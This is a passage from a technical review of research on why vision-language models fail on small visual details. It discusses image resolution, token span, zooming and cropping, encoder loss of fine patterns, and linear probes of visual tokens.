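Gemini can help separate these possibilities because its token count depends on the resolution setting and hardly at all on image size. At the high setting, any 4:3 image becomes 38×28 tokens. To read letters, Gemini 3.8 Flash needed them to be 0.15 of a token high on the smallest canvas but only 0.06 on the largest. Vohra and Xu suspect this is because Gemini first shrinks large images to a fixed long side, about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at this setting, and leaves smaller images alone. Each token of a large image would then cover a patch 60 to 70 pixels wide and carry more detail than a token of a small image.

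Google does not publish these pixel sizes, and the estimate assumes that Gemini needs letters of the same received height on every canvas. But results from the smallest canvas support the idea that pixels matter more than tokens here. By this estimate, even the low setting keeps that canvas at full size, while using about a quarter as many tokens as the high setting. The readable size was nearly the same, at 4.4 pixels on low and 4.2 on high. However, the exam had no letters below 4 pixels, so it could have missed a larger benefit from the extra tokens.

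Neither pixels nor token span can explain how Qwen fails the alignment test. Its hosting service passes on the three smaller canvases at full size, so a letter keeps the same pixels and token span on all three, and a larger canvas only adds gray background. Yet Qwen's readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the canvas grew. Luna and Sol also receive these canvases at full size under OpenAI's default setting, and their readable size stayed at 6 pixels or less. Qwen's extra errors look more like trouble with long visual sequences than a result of coarse tokens.

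When the text was less than half the readable size, no model read any code correctly, and each model reported a reading in at most 14% of cases. So a model that lacks the detail does not always invent an answer. The question's format probably matters a lot, because there is no plausible guess for an exact code, but there is for "What type of bird is this?"

### From printed codes to objects

Reading a ringed label is among the easiest tests of small detail. Vohra and Xu tried to use the sizes at which labels were readable to decide when to split real photographs into tiles for 601 multiple-choice questions. They assumed that the relevant detail was 16 pixels high and split a photograph only if the service would otherwise make a detail of that size unreadable. For Claude and Gemini, this rule left at least 96% of the photographs whole, and accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than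 when they split every photograph.

The median target in the V* questions was 36 pixels across its shorter side, well above the 16 pixels in the rule, yet tiles still raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points. Tiles may help for several reasons, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model can identify every object larger than the smallest letter it can read.

Li and colleagues tested recognition of letters, shapes and objects from 4 to 48 pixels in size on 448×448-pixel canvases. Recognition stopped improving at around 12 pixels, less than half the width of a token in Qwen3-VL or a newer Claude model. Questions that required counting, ordering or spatial reasoning over the same targets remained difficult at larger sizes. Low resolution is unlikely to explain those failures, since recognition had already leveled off.

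The 12 pixels in this benchmark and the 4 or 5 in the eye exam are not directly comparable, because accuracy levels off at 12 pixels in the benchmark, while 4 or 5 is where a model succeeds half the time in the eye exam. The models and targets also differ.

### The same token span with more to do

Shi and colleagues (October 2026) argue that VLMs miss small objects because the object's token span is too small or because the load, meaning how much the model must search and report in one answer, is too high. They gave each model an image and a picture of the target, such as a symbol from an architectural drawing, and asked for the center of every instance. They counted a returned point as a hit if it lay within half a target's width of the true center. The full study used 12 models and about 187,000 requests.

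On controlled images, models found gradually more of the targets as the token span increased, with no sharp threshold. The span at which they found half the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28 across models. A rule such as "an object needs at least one token" would be too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

With Gemini 3.8, Shi and colleagues could change the number of tokens without changing the pixels they sent. The model found 44% of 8-pixel targets at the smallest token budget, 54% at the middle one and 71% at the largest. The effect was much smaller in the eye exam, where Gemini's token setting hardly mattered on the smallest canvas. The tasks may explain the difference. In the eye exam, the model reads one label marked by a ring, while here it has to pick out several targets among similar-looking distractors and give a position for each.

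The span needed to reach 90% on both recall and precision also fell from 0.76 for Gemini 3.8 to 0.29 for Gemini 4, although both models receive about 1,090 tokens per image. If both resize images the same way, Gemini 3.8 was missing objects whose details had survived the resizing. But Google may have changed the resizing, and the comparison can't show whether Gemini 4 has better visual tokens or makes better use of similar ones.

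Load has a large effect of its own. With the canvas, tokens and span held fixed, Qwen3-VL found every target when there were two but only 22% when there were 96. In another test, Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one image for GPT-5.6. The share of targets it found fell from 77% to 47%, although packed images contained a median of only four targets. Coarser tokens don't explain the drop, because the number of tokens per target stayed the same.

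More pixels can even make a model worse at finding targets. On 14 full drawing sheets, GPT-5.6 had more tokens per target in high-resolution mode than with images 1,600 pixels wide, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed targets and false finds, fell from 0.89 to 0.33.

On a page of dense text, every visual token has to represent several characters. A ringed code may put five characters into one token, but the tokens around it are nearly empty. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) measures text density as the number of characters on a page divided by the number of visual tokens, so a page of 2,000 characters in 256 tokens has about eight characters per token. Across 192 combinations of resolution and layout, models made more recognition errors when the text was denser.

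### What happens as resolution rises

If coarse tokens cause many errors, accuracy should rise as a model receives more of the original image. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on V* with three open models. When the models received about one-seventeenth of the original pixels, they answered 48–59% of the questions correctly. At full resolution, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 79–84%. InternVL3-8B, which could not take the images at full size, reached 70% at its finest setting. Resolution matters on this benchmark, but the two Qwen models still missed about a fifth of the questions when the images were not resized.

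Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked at a wider range, with 26 open models and images from 224 pixels to 8K. They describe the error rate as

$$L(N,R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ now stands for the number of parameters in the language model and $R$ for the number of visual tokens. The constant $e_\infty$ is the error that would remain if both grew without limit. For Qwen models, the median $\beta$ was 0.17. Doubling the visual tokens then multiplies the last term by $2^{-0.17} \approx 0.89$, a reduction of 11%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about a third. For InternVL models, the number of tokens changed so little with image size that most fits could not determine $\beta$.

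The remaining error, $e_\infty$, depended strongly on the skill a question required. It was close to zero for text reading and object identification in most kinds of scene, but 0.78 for reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes. This supports the resolution account for questions like "What type of bird is this?", although the near-zero values are extrapolations that assume a larger language model as well as more tokens.

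Zhao and colleagues also tracked each question separately within each series of models. In 31% of these question-series pairs, accuracy averaged over all sizes and resolutions was below 20%. They describe these questions as wrong at every scale, although a question that only the largest settings solve could also average below 20%. Still, the probability of the right answer rose by only 0.014 between the smallest and largest settings, compared with 0.239 for questions in the middle range, so more resolution apparently did little for most of them.

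A curve like this is harder to interpret when enlarging an image adds no detail. *Can't Find Waldo* (September 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, with images enlarged by interpolation or surrounded by white space. Depending on the model and the change, 29–49% of initially wrong answers became right. Llama-3.2-11B answered half of the questions wrong at first, but only 11% of all questions stayed wrong under every condition.

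These results don't establish that most of the errors came from an unlucky division into tokens. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 pixels, so enlarging a photograph by interpolation should barely change what the model receives. Yet doing so turned about 31% of its wrong answers right and, on average, about 25% of its right answers wrong. Some of these changes therefore probably reflect answers that were close to a toss-up, or noise in the grading. Counting a question as recoverable after one success in many attempts also makes lucky guesses more likely to count.

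### Detail lost in merging and distinctions never learned

Like resizing, merging image patches can remove detail. In *RVLM*, Khosla, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two VLMs with the same architecture and data, except that one merged patches in fixed squares and the other merged neighboring patches that looked alike. The second model used 21.5% fewer tokens and did slightly better on average over 35 tasks, with gains in counting, segmentation and depth estimation.

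The model that merges tokens did worse when the answer took up very little of the image. Its accuracy fell by 4.9 points on questions about infographics and by 3.3 points on a test of finding controls in screenshots. Khosla and colleagues found that merging sometimes absorbed thin text into a larger surrounding region. Because the two models differ only in how they form tokens, this is fairly direct evidence that merging can make a model lose detail that was present in the pixels.

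An encoder that never learned a distinction is a separate problem from coarse tokens. The CLIP-blind pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* are an early example. The 2024 paper tested models on 300 simple questions about 150 of these image pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and gave credit only when a model answered correctly for both images. People averaged 95.7%. Among the models, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above the 25% expected from guessing.

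They also tested encoders directly by having them match pictures to short descriptions, using 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference. Raising the input of OpenAI's CLIP from 224 to 336 pixels gave it 2.25 times as many patches, but its score rose only from 19.3% to 20.0%, a gain of one pair out of 135. SigLIP, a related encoder, went from 37.8% to 37.0% when its input rose from 224 to 384 pixels. Switching from CLIP to SigLIP at 224 pixels nearly doubled the score, so pictures of that size had enough detail for an encoder with different training and more parameters to tell many more of them apart.

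The scores for individual kinds of difference deserve much less weight. CLIP's orientation score fell from 13.3% to zero at the higher resolution, a change of only two pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting these categories individually, because one pair is worth 6.67 points.

If a model doesn't improve at higher resolution, that doesn't prove its encoder missed the distinction, although more pixels can't add a distinction the encoder hasn't learned to represent. CLIP-blind pairs come from comparing one summary vector per image, while a VLM such as LLaVA-1.5 receives a vector for every patch. Those patch vectors may encode which way the dog is facing even if the summary vector doesn't.

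## If zooming in fixes the answer, were the tokens too coarse?

When Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 an enlarged crop of the right place, its errors on small text fell by about half. The original tokens may have been too coarse to show the letters, but the crop could also have helped in other ways. Besides adding detail and giving the object more tokens, it removed the surroundings, which may have distracted the model, and moved the boundaries between tokens.

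### Same pixels, more tokens

Ge and colleagues separated these effects in three open models. They started with wrong answers that became right when the model also received an enlarged crop of the object from the original image, but not when it received a crop of a random place. Then they replaced the crop with weaker forms of help. The table shows the percentage of these errors that each form of help fixed, with the result for a random region in brackets. It covers 1,193 errors on V* and ZoomBench, another test of small details, where shrinking the image had removed at least half of its pixels.

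| Help | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's stored tokens, added a second time | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| The object's stored tokens, with all other visual tokens removed | 14 (6) | 21 (15) | 27 (16) |
| The shrunken image with the background masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| A crop of the shrunken image, not enlarged | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| A crop of the shrunken image, enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

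Repeating the stored tokens fixed very little, but enlarging pixels the model had already received fixed about two-thirds or more of the errors. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name a color. The correct answer, purple, was visible in the shrunken image, but the model answered correctly only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels eight times per side.

Ge and colleagues conclude that most of these errors did not come from missing pixels, which rules out resizing as their cause. The tokens may still have been too coarse, as the resolution account claims, because the encoder has to compress each patch into a vector and can lose the purple there.

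It also counts against one version of the readout account, in which the tokens contain the answer but the background tokens obscure it. If that were the usual problem, removing the background tokens should have fixed far more errors. But perhaps the model uses a fact only when many tokens carry it. In the purple example, the enlarged object covers about 64 times as many tokens as before. Repeating the stored tokens 64 times would test this, but Ge and colleagues added them only once.

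How often a model needs new pixels depends on how much preprocessing shrinks the image. When preprocessing kept one pixel in 17, new pixels were necessary for 23% of the corrected errors on V*, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA. When it kept one in four, the shares were 12%, 23% and 23%. These are upper limits, because enlarging the old pixels further fixed some of the remaining errors. Enlarging objects helped up to 6–12 times their initial size per side, while enlarging text stopped helping at about four times and made results worse at much larger sizes.

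Zooming in raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on V* by 11 to 15 points even at full resolution, where a zoom adds no pixels.

### Fine patterns fade inside the encoder

If enlarging the same pixels helps, the encoder may be losing detail that is present in its input. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, November 2026) looked for this loss in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model's encoder projects each 16×16-pixel patch to a vector, and the patches exchange information through 27 layers. A merging step then combines each 2×2 block into one visual token, which covers 32×32 pixels.

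The team trained a linear decoder to reconstruct 32×32-pixel pieces of images, once from the patch projections and once from the final visual tokens, and compared how well coarse and fine patterns survived. For stripes two pixels wide (eight light-dark cycles across a token's 32 pixels), the reconstruction from the patch projections kept 0.928 of the original amplitude, while the reconstruction from the final tokens kept only 0.447. For overall brightness, the reconstruction from the final tokens kept 0.995.

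The amplitude understates the loss, because a reconstruction can contain stripes of the right width in the wrong places. A second score, $R^2$, measures how closely the reconstructed pattern matches the original:

$$R^2(f) = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat X - X|^2}{\sum |X|^2}.$$

Here $X$ is the part of the original image at fineness $f$, and $\hat X$ is its reconstruction. At eight cycles per token, $R^2$ was 0.922 for the patch projections but below zero for the final tokens, so a reconstruction without the stripes would have had a smaller error. At four cycles, $R^2$ fell from 0.985 for the patch projections to 0.137 for the final tokens. The merging step alone still allowed an $R^2$ of 0.847 at four cycles, so most of the loss seems to come from the layers before it.

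In another test, the team shifted a striped pattern by half a period, swapping the light and dark stripes. They measured the cosine distance between the vectors for the two patterns, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 2 for opposite ones. At four cycles per token, the distance was 1.634 after the patch projection but only 0.047 in the final tokens, so the encoder had made two clearly different inputs almost identical.

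These results support the resolution account and help explain why enlarging an image works even though it adds no new detail. Doubling the image's size turns a pattern with eight cycles per token into one with four, which the encoder preserves better.

However, a linear decoder that reads one token can miss information that the encoder stores in a more complex form or in neighboring tokens. The encoder may also discard the exact position of stripes and keep what it needs for recognition. In the eye exam, Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the same family, could read letters about five pixels high, with strokes probably only about a pixel thick. It could hardly do that if its encoder lost every pattern this fine.

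### Counts that a classifier reads and the model misses

*ResVision* also reports a case where the tokens seem to contain more than the language model uses. It tested strips ten tokens wide, each containing 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 or 20 objects, with 60 strips for each count. A linear classifier was trained on 45 strips per count to identify the count from the frozen visual tokens. It made no mistakes on the remaining 15 strips per count.

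The language model had to count the objects in the same test strips. It was right at least 93% of the time with 6 or 8 objects, 26.7% of the time with 10 (one object per token), and never with more than 10.

This result may not show a readout failure, because the classifier may not be counting. It only has to choose among seven numbers, and it could infer the right one from spacing. A 320-pixel strip has one object every 53 pixels on average if there are 6, and one every 16 pixels if there are 20. If the objects are all the same size, the classifier could also use the total area they cover. The team arranged each strip independently but does not report keeping spacing or total area constant. Varying object size independently of number would have removed the area cue.

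Even a classifier that relies on area would show that the tokens for 12 objects differ from those for 15, so the encoder has not erased the difference. But it wouldn't show that the tokens represent the objects separately, which the language model may need to count them. The comparison also favors the classifier, which learned the seven possible answers from examples, while the language model had to produce the exact number without any examples. An answer of "11" for 12 objects would count as completely wrong.

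Because every strip was ten tokens wide, adding objects always meant more objects per token. The model may have failed with 12 objects because they were too crowded, or because it counts poorly beyond ten. Enlarging the strips would separate these explanations. If enlarging them helped and the original tokens already contained the count, zooming in would have repaired a readout failure.

Resizing whole images according to how much fine structure each contained gave mixed results. On the counting benchmark CountQA, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's accuracy fell slightly, from 77.3% to 75.7%. VLMsAreBiased tests images that conflict with familiar expectations, with questions such as how many stripes are in a shoe logo. On that benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 75.0%, and three other models gained 3 to 8 points.

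Resizing can therefore correct errors that look like prior override. The model may have guessed because it couldn't make out the stripes, as with the tiny blue banana, or resizing may have made the stripes clear enough to outweigh its prior.

### A one-pixel change can fix the answer

Some models use an image's exact dimensions to decide how to divide it, so adding one row of pixels can change the whole token grid. In one photograph, the number 24 appears below the name "LOPEZ". A one-pixel difference in height made MiniCPM-V-4.5 divide the image into two tiles instead of four, and its answer changed from "24" to "1". When researchers kept the two-tile tokens but told the model where to read, it answered "24", so those tokens had not lost the number.

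Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, tested whether the tokens were too coarse in 300 errors from four model families. In each case, a different grid or tiling of the same image corrected the answer. They then asked the model to transcribe the relevant text from the tokens that had produced the error. Where necessary, they described the text or its location, but they never supplied the answer. The model transcribed the text completely in 178 cases (59.3%).

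In those cases, the original tokens contained the answer, even though re-encoding also fixed the error. This is the most direct evidence that success after re-encoding does not prove the original tokens were too coarse. In the other 122 cases, the tokens may have lost detail, or the model may have failed to read text that was still there.

The 59.3% figure doesn't apply to errors in general, because Lin and colleagues selected errors that a change of grid could correct. The location cues may also have worked by helping the model find the text. In the LOPEZ photograph, for example, the model might have been looking at another number.

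In an experiment on LLaVA-NeXT, Lin and colleagues blocked attention from the text to the region with the answer and compared this with blocking the same number of other visual tokens. With the grid that produced right answers, blocking the region changed 82.1% of answers after subtracting the effect of the comparison. With the grid that produced wrong answers, it changed only 38.5%. For the transcription task, the effect was about the same with both grids, at 71.8% and 74.4%. So with the grid that produced wrong answers, the region still strongly influenced what the model transcribed but had less influence on its answer to the original question.

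In 147 of the 178 cases, at least one of several prompts to use the text also corrected the answer. These prompts asked the model to check its answer, pointed it to the text, or had it read the text before answering.

### Improving answers without new pixels

Cropping also removes distractions, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiDe* is the main reason zooming works. They enlarged whole V* images without cropping and found no consistent improvement in Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3. When they kept the resolution fixed and gradually masked everything outside the marked objects, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose. It rose further when they trimmed the empty areas, which reduced the number of tokens, and fell when they added more empty space.

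The results of Ge and colleagues suggest that background is a less common problem when images are shrunk a lot. Close to full resolution, masking the background or reusing the stored tokens fixed most of the errors that zooming could fix. In more heavily shrunken images, masking the background fixed only 23–38% of these errors, and masking everything except a random region fixed 9–15%. *HiDe*'s conclusion that background matters more than object size therefore seems too broad.

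Masking isn't a clean test of readout either, because it both shows the model where the answer is and changes the object's tokens, which no longer mix with the background in the encoder. This second effect may be substantial. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, masking the background before encoding beat the random control by 14 to 23 points, while removing the background tokens only inside the language model beat it by 6 to 11 points.

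In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues used a milder intervention that relies on the model's own attention. They first used 100 examples to find the tenth of the layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence. For a new question, they averaged the attention in those layers, removed isolated peaks and smoothed the result into a map $\tilde e$ with values between 0 and 1. Each pixel $I$ of the image then became

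$$\hat I = (0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde e)\, I.$$

A pixel with the highest attention keeps its brightness, and one with no attention becomes half as bright. The model then answers the question again from the darkened image. The darkening adds no pixels and enlarges nothing.

They tested eight models on the same kinds of questions they used in their attention analysis. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers and the net share of errors repaired.

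| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Net share of errors repaired | Attention came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | 18% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | 9% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | 19% | Same model |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | 21% | Same model |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | 11% | Same model |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | 20% | Same model |
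| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | 19% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | 17% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

Every model improved, but most errors remained. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, but its attention map came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the gain doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT-7B had found the evidence itself. Liu and colleagues used Qwen's attention for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models because extracting attention from those models took too much memory. The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

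The wording of the prompt may explain part of the improvement. The prompt used with the highlighted image also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region, which could raise an exact-match score by discouraging paraphrases. An instruction to focus on relevant evidence, without any highlighting, changed the models' average scores by less than one point. But that instruction didn't mention using words from the picture, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

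If highlighting itself accounts for most of the gain, the original pixels were enough to answer the additional questions correctly. Missing pixels are then an unlikely cause of those errors, which fits the claim that models underuse what they attend to. But the original tokens may still have lacked the answer, because the encoder processes the darkened image again and produces different tokens. Veikherman and colleagues avoided this problem by increasing attention from the text to the object's existing tokens, which in one example changed the answer from "wood" to "glass".

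### Finding the object and still answering wrong

If coarse tokens were the only problem, a model should answer correctly once it has enlarged the right region. *PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pinpoint-Bench to measure how often models still answer wrong after doing so. The benchmark has 433 questions about large, cluttered images, where the object occupies 0.07% of the image on average. The questions give no hints about the object's location. People marked the exact outline of each object, so researchers can check whether a model's crops include it.

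Mini-o3, a model that crops an image repeatedly before answering, included at least part of the object in its crops for 78.5% of questions but answered only 44.3% of all questions correctly. Gong and colleagues attribute the gap to "inattentional blindness", meaning that the model has the object in view but fails to recognize it. On 166 questions (38.3%), a crop contained part of the object and Mini-o3 still answered wrong.

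But the benchmark counts a crop as successful if it contains even one pixel of the object, so the crop might show only the object's edge. Gong and colleagues say that Mini-o3 tends to choose large, imprecise boxes. A crop with half the width and height of the original image makes the object at most twice as wide and twice as tall, which may not be enough for an object this small. Some of the 166 errors could therefore come from coarse tokens.

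The PixelEyes model uses a separate segmentation tool to outline the object and crop closely around it. Its 4B version's crops included the object in 76.9% of questions, about as often as Mini-o3's, but it answered only 115 of those questions wrong. The two systems also differ in their base models and training, so tighter crops may explain only part of the difference in errors.

The same tool raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 42.3% to 68.4% without any training. The crops included the object in 90.0% of questions, so the model answered at least a fifth of all questions incorrectly even though a crop contained the object.

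In one of the remaining failures, PixelEyes had to read the hour hand of a tower clock. It cropped the clock face, described the hour hand as lying between 4 and 5, and gave the wrong hour. More detail would probably not have helped much. The encoder may not represent the position of clock hands well enough, or the language model may not be able to turn that position into a time, and we can't tell which from a failed zoom.

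A close crop can also remove information the model needs. *ResVision* tested whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could locate an enlarged detail in the complete scene, using 50 images. When the model saw the crop together with the whole image, its accuracy was 72% at every scale from one to four times. With only the enlarged crop, its accuracy was 40–58%. A model that fails after a zoom may therefore lack context rather than the ability to identify the object.

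Keeping the whole image doesn't always prevent this. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked what is prohibited when driving on a street. Given only the full photograph, it correctly answered "speeding". When it also received a crop of a sign that said "SLOW DOWN!", it answered "slow down". The crop made the words easier to read but made the model more likely to repeat them instead of answering the question.

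In another of their examples, the model correctly identified the brown powder on a drink as cocoa both with and without a crop. Shen and colleagues also compared the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer before and after cropping. On two benchmarks of ordinary photographs, this probability stayed the same or fell for many questions, mainly those where it was already high. A drop doesn't necessarily mean that the crop made the answer worse, because the probability measures the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

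## Do the visual tokens already contain the right answer?

Zooming in replaces the visual tokens, so even when it leads to the right answer, it gives only indirect evidence about the original tokens. Probes test the original tokens directly.

### How a probe locates a loss

Researchers train the same kind of classifier on the encoder's output, on the connector's output and on the visual tokens inside the language model, then compare each classifier's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. If the classifiers score 90%, 88% and 87% but the model answers only 30% of the questions correctly, the information seems to have survived into the language model. A drop from 90% to 40% at the connector would suggest that the connector lost the information. A score of 40% on the encoder's output would suggest that it was lost in the encoder or when the image was resized beforehand.

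For a state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, a linear probe predicts

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \left( W h_{\ell,t} + b \right)_y ,$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers. The matrix $W$ has one row per answer, so the probe computes one score for each answer and picks the highest. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, while the VLM stays frozen. For a quantity such as an angle, researchers use a linear regression that outputs the number itself.

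Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the states. But even a linear probe can memorize its training examples. With 15 possible answers and states of 4,096 numbers, $W$ has more than 61,000 weights. The probe therefore has to score well above chance on images or objects left out of its training. Researchers also train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels. If that probe does well too, the first one's score is weak evidence of what the states contain.

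These controls do not catch correlated cues, such as the total area of the objects in the counting strips. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, which used drawings of five lettered nodes connected by arrows. Their first probe for reading the color of node A from the states of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 100% on some patches because it had learned to output whatever color the patch contained, whether or not the patch belonged to node A. They fixed this by adding drawings without a node A and giving the probe an extra label for them.

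### Bird species and dog breeds

Many probing studies test colors, positions or angles. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also tests fine identity, which the egret question depends on. Each model saw photographs of birds and dogs and picked the species or breed from a list. Guessing would be right 6.6% of the time, which implies about 15 options.

At each stage, they averaged each image's token vectors into one vector and trained a logistic regression probe on these averages. They tested the probes on new photographs and ran the shuffled-label control. The table gives the percentage correct.

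| Model and images | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Probe on decoder output | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, dogs | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, birds | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, dogs | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, birds | 92.2 | 94.0 | 60.7 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, dogs | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, dogs | 91.0 | 86.9 | 51.3 | 49.4 |

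The probes on the connector's output did far better than the models. If $p$ is such a probe's accuracy and $a$ is the model's, both in percent and on the same images, the probe must be right on at least

$$\frac{p-a}{100-a}$$

of the images that the model gets wrong. This comes to 86% for LLaVA-1.5 on dogs and 81% on birds. If coarse tokens had caused most of these errors, the probe should have failed on most of these images.

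However, the question names the central object of the photograph, and an object that fills much of the picture covers many of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about a bird that covers only two or three tokens, where the resolution account is most plausible.

The probe may also rely on the background. An albatross often appears over the sea, and averaging all tokens includes the sea in the vector. In a separate test on everyday objects, Chandhok and colleagues replaced each object with a silhouette and kept the background. The probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder still identified 60.0% of the objects, compared with 44.3% when the silhouette stood on plain white. So backgrounds contain usable hints, although removing the background from intact objects made the probes more accurate.

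The probe also learns from labeled photographs of every breed on the list, while the VLM may have seen few of those breeds paired with their names. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. The tokens may clearly separate a Pekinese from a Shih-tzu even if the language model never learned which pattern goes with which name, which would still be a retrieval failure. In a related result, *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models matched shapes and faces much better when they could name them, even when their internal states retained enough information to match the unfamiliar ones.

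The probes' low scores on the decoder's output are harder to interpret. Last-layer states mainly serve to predict the next word, and those at earlier positions cannot affect the first word of the answer, so a drop there may be harmless. It is better to compare the probes' scores on the connector's output with the model's answers, and that gap stays large even with a 34B language model.

### Slant and depth

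Most of the evidence that visual tokens contain unused information concerns geometry. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on six tasks that depend more on vision than on knowledge, such as finding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The VLMs often scored at chance, and their choices resembled those they made without the image. Yet probes on the visual representations were about as accurate at every layer of the VLM as on the image encoder alone.

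Fu and colleagues then looked for the part of the model that limited performance. Learning a better prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model produced the largest improvement and the largest reduction in bias toward particular answer options. This supports the readout account in a way that a probe can't. Training only the language model leaves the visual tokens unchanged, so whatever the trained model gets right from the picture must have been in those tokens already. But the original model may have lacked the skill that the task required, so the improvement does not show that it had worked out the right answer and lost it.

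*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on pictures of two dotted surfaces that meet in a fold. Only the changing size and spacing of the dots shows how steeply the surfaces slant. When asked for the angle, the VLMs mostly gave one of a few values, such as 0° or 45°, regardless of the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was off by 48.3° on average.

A linear regression on the same model's visual tokens did much better. The researchers averaged the 64 tokens of each picture, trained the regression on 2,000 pictures and tested it on 400 others. Its $R^2$ was 0.828, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Its mean error was 14.5°, compared with 10.2° for LLaVA-1.5 and 10.5° for PaliGemma. A probe could recover almost none of the geometry before the encoder's first layer, so the encoder had to extract it from the dots.

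The regression had the advantage of 2,000 examples showing how the tokens map to degrees. Giving the VLMs four labeled examples in the prompt did not help, but fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on the training pictures reduced its error to 4.7°, much less than the regression's. Because the fine-tuning targeted the layers that combine image and text, the tokens probably already contained more information about slant than the regression recovered from their average. But slant is a property of the whole picture, so tokens that encode it well can still lack small details such as the shape of a bird's bill.

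*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) examined depth using rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and other simple shapes on a flat floor. The models judged statements, such as that one object would fit between two others. Qwen3-VL-4B was right 61.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 63.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Dan averaged the visual tokens covering each object and trained a regression on these averages to predict the object's distance from the camera. In the 4B model, $R^2$ was 0.86 at the language model's input and 0.93 at layer 16. In the 8B model, it was 0.61 at the input and 0.89 at layer 28. Qwen3-VL adds visual features again in the first three layers, so a probe at the input alone would have missed part of what the 8B model received.

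A regression can predict depth even if the model hasn't recovered the three-dimensional layout. Dan gave the same kind of regression each object's exact position and size in the picture instead of the model's states, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.87. A more flexible method reached 0.95. All the objects stand on the same floor, so distant ones appear higher in the picture, and a probe can use that height to infer depth. The visual tokens may therefore contain only the objects' positions in the picture, in a form that makes depth easy to calculate.

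Even a probe at the answer position can mislead about whether the model had the right answer. For statements where the flat picture suggests the wrong answer (leaving out those about which object is closer), a probe there recovered the truth 65.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the 4B model's own answers. But a classifier that used only the picture measurements, without access to the model, scored 65.2%. The probe could therefore have computed the answer from the same measurements, rather than recovering an answer the model had but failed to give.

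Dan also tested whether the decoded depth affects the answers. Dan swapped two objects' depths in the visual tokens at layer 12, making the change four times its natural size. This flipped only 6.7–8.8% of the answers about which object was closer, compared with 2.1–2.9% for random changes of similar size. The models use this information, but not much, and the edits may have changed the objects' encoded height in the picture as well as their depth.

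Neither coarse visual tokens nor failed readout explains all of these errors. When Dan gave the two models the objects' floor coordinates as text, without a picture, they were right only 53.0% and 55.8% of the time. A model that cannot judge the relation from exact coordinates would probably still fail even if it read them perfectly from the image.

### Arrows and arrangements

In Yoshida and colleagues' drawings, Qwen3-VL-8B named the color of a node correctly 95.5% of the time. It scored 53.9% on the direction of an arrow between two nodes, where chance is 50%, and 55.9% on whether a path led from one node to another through a third.

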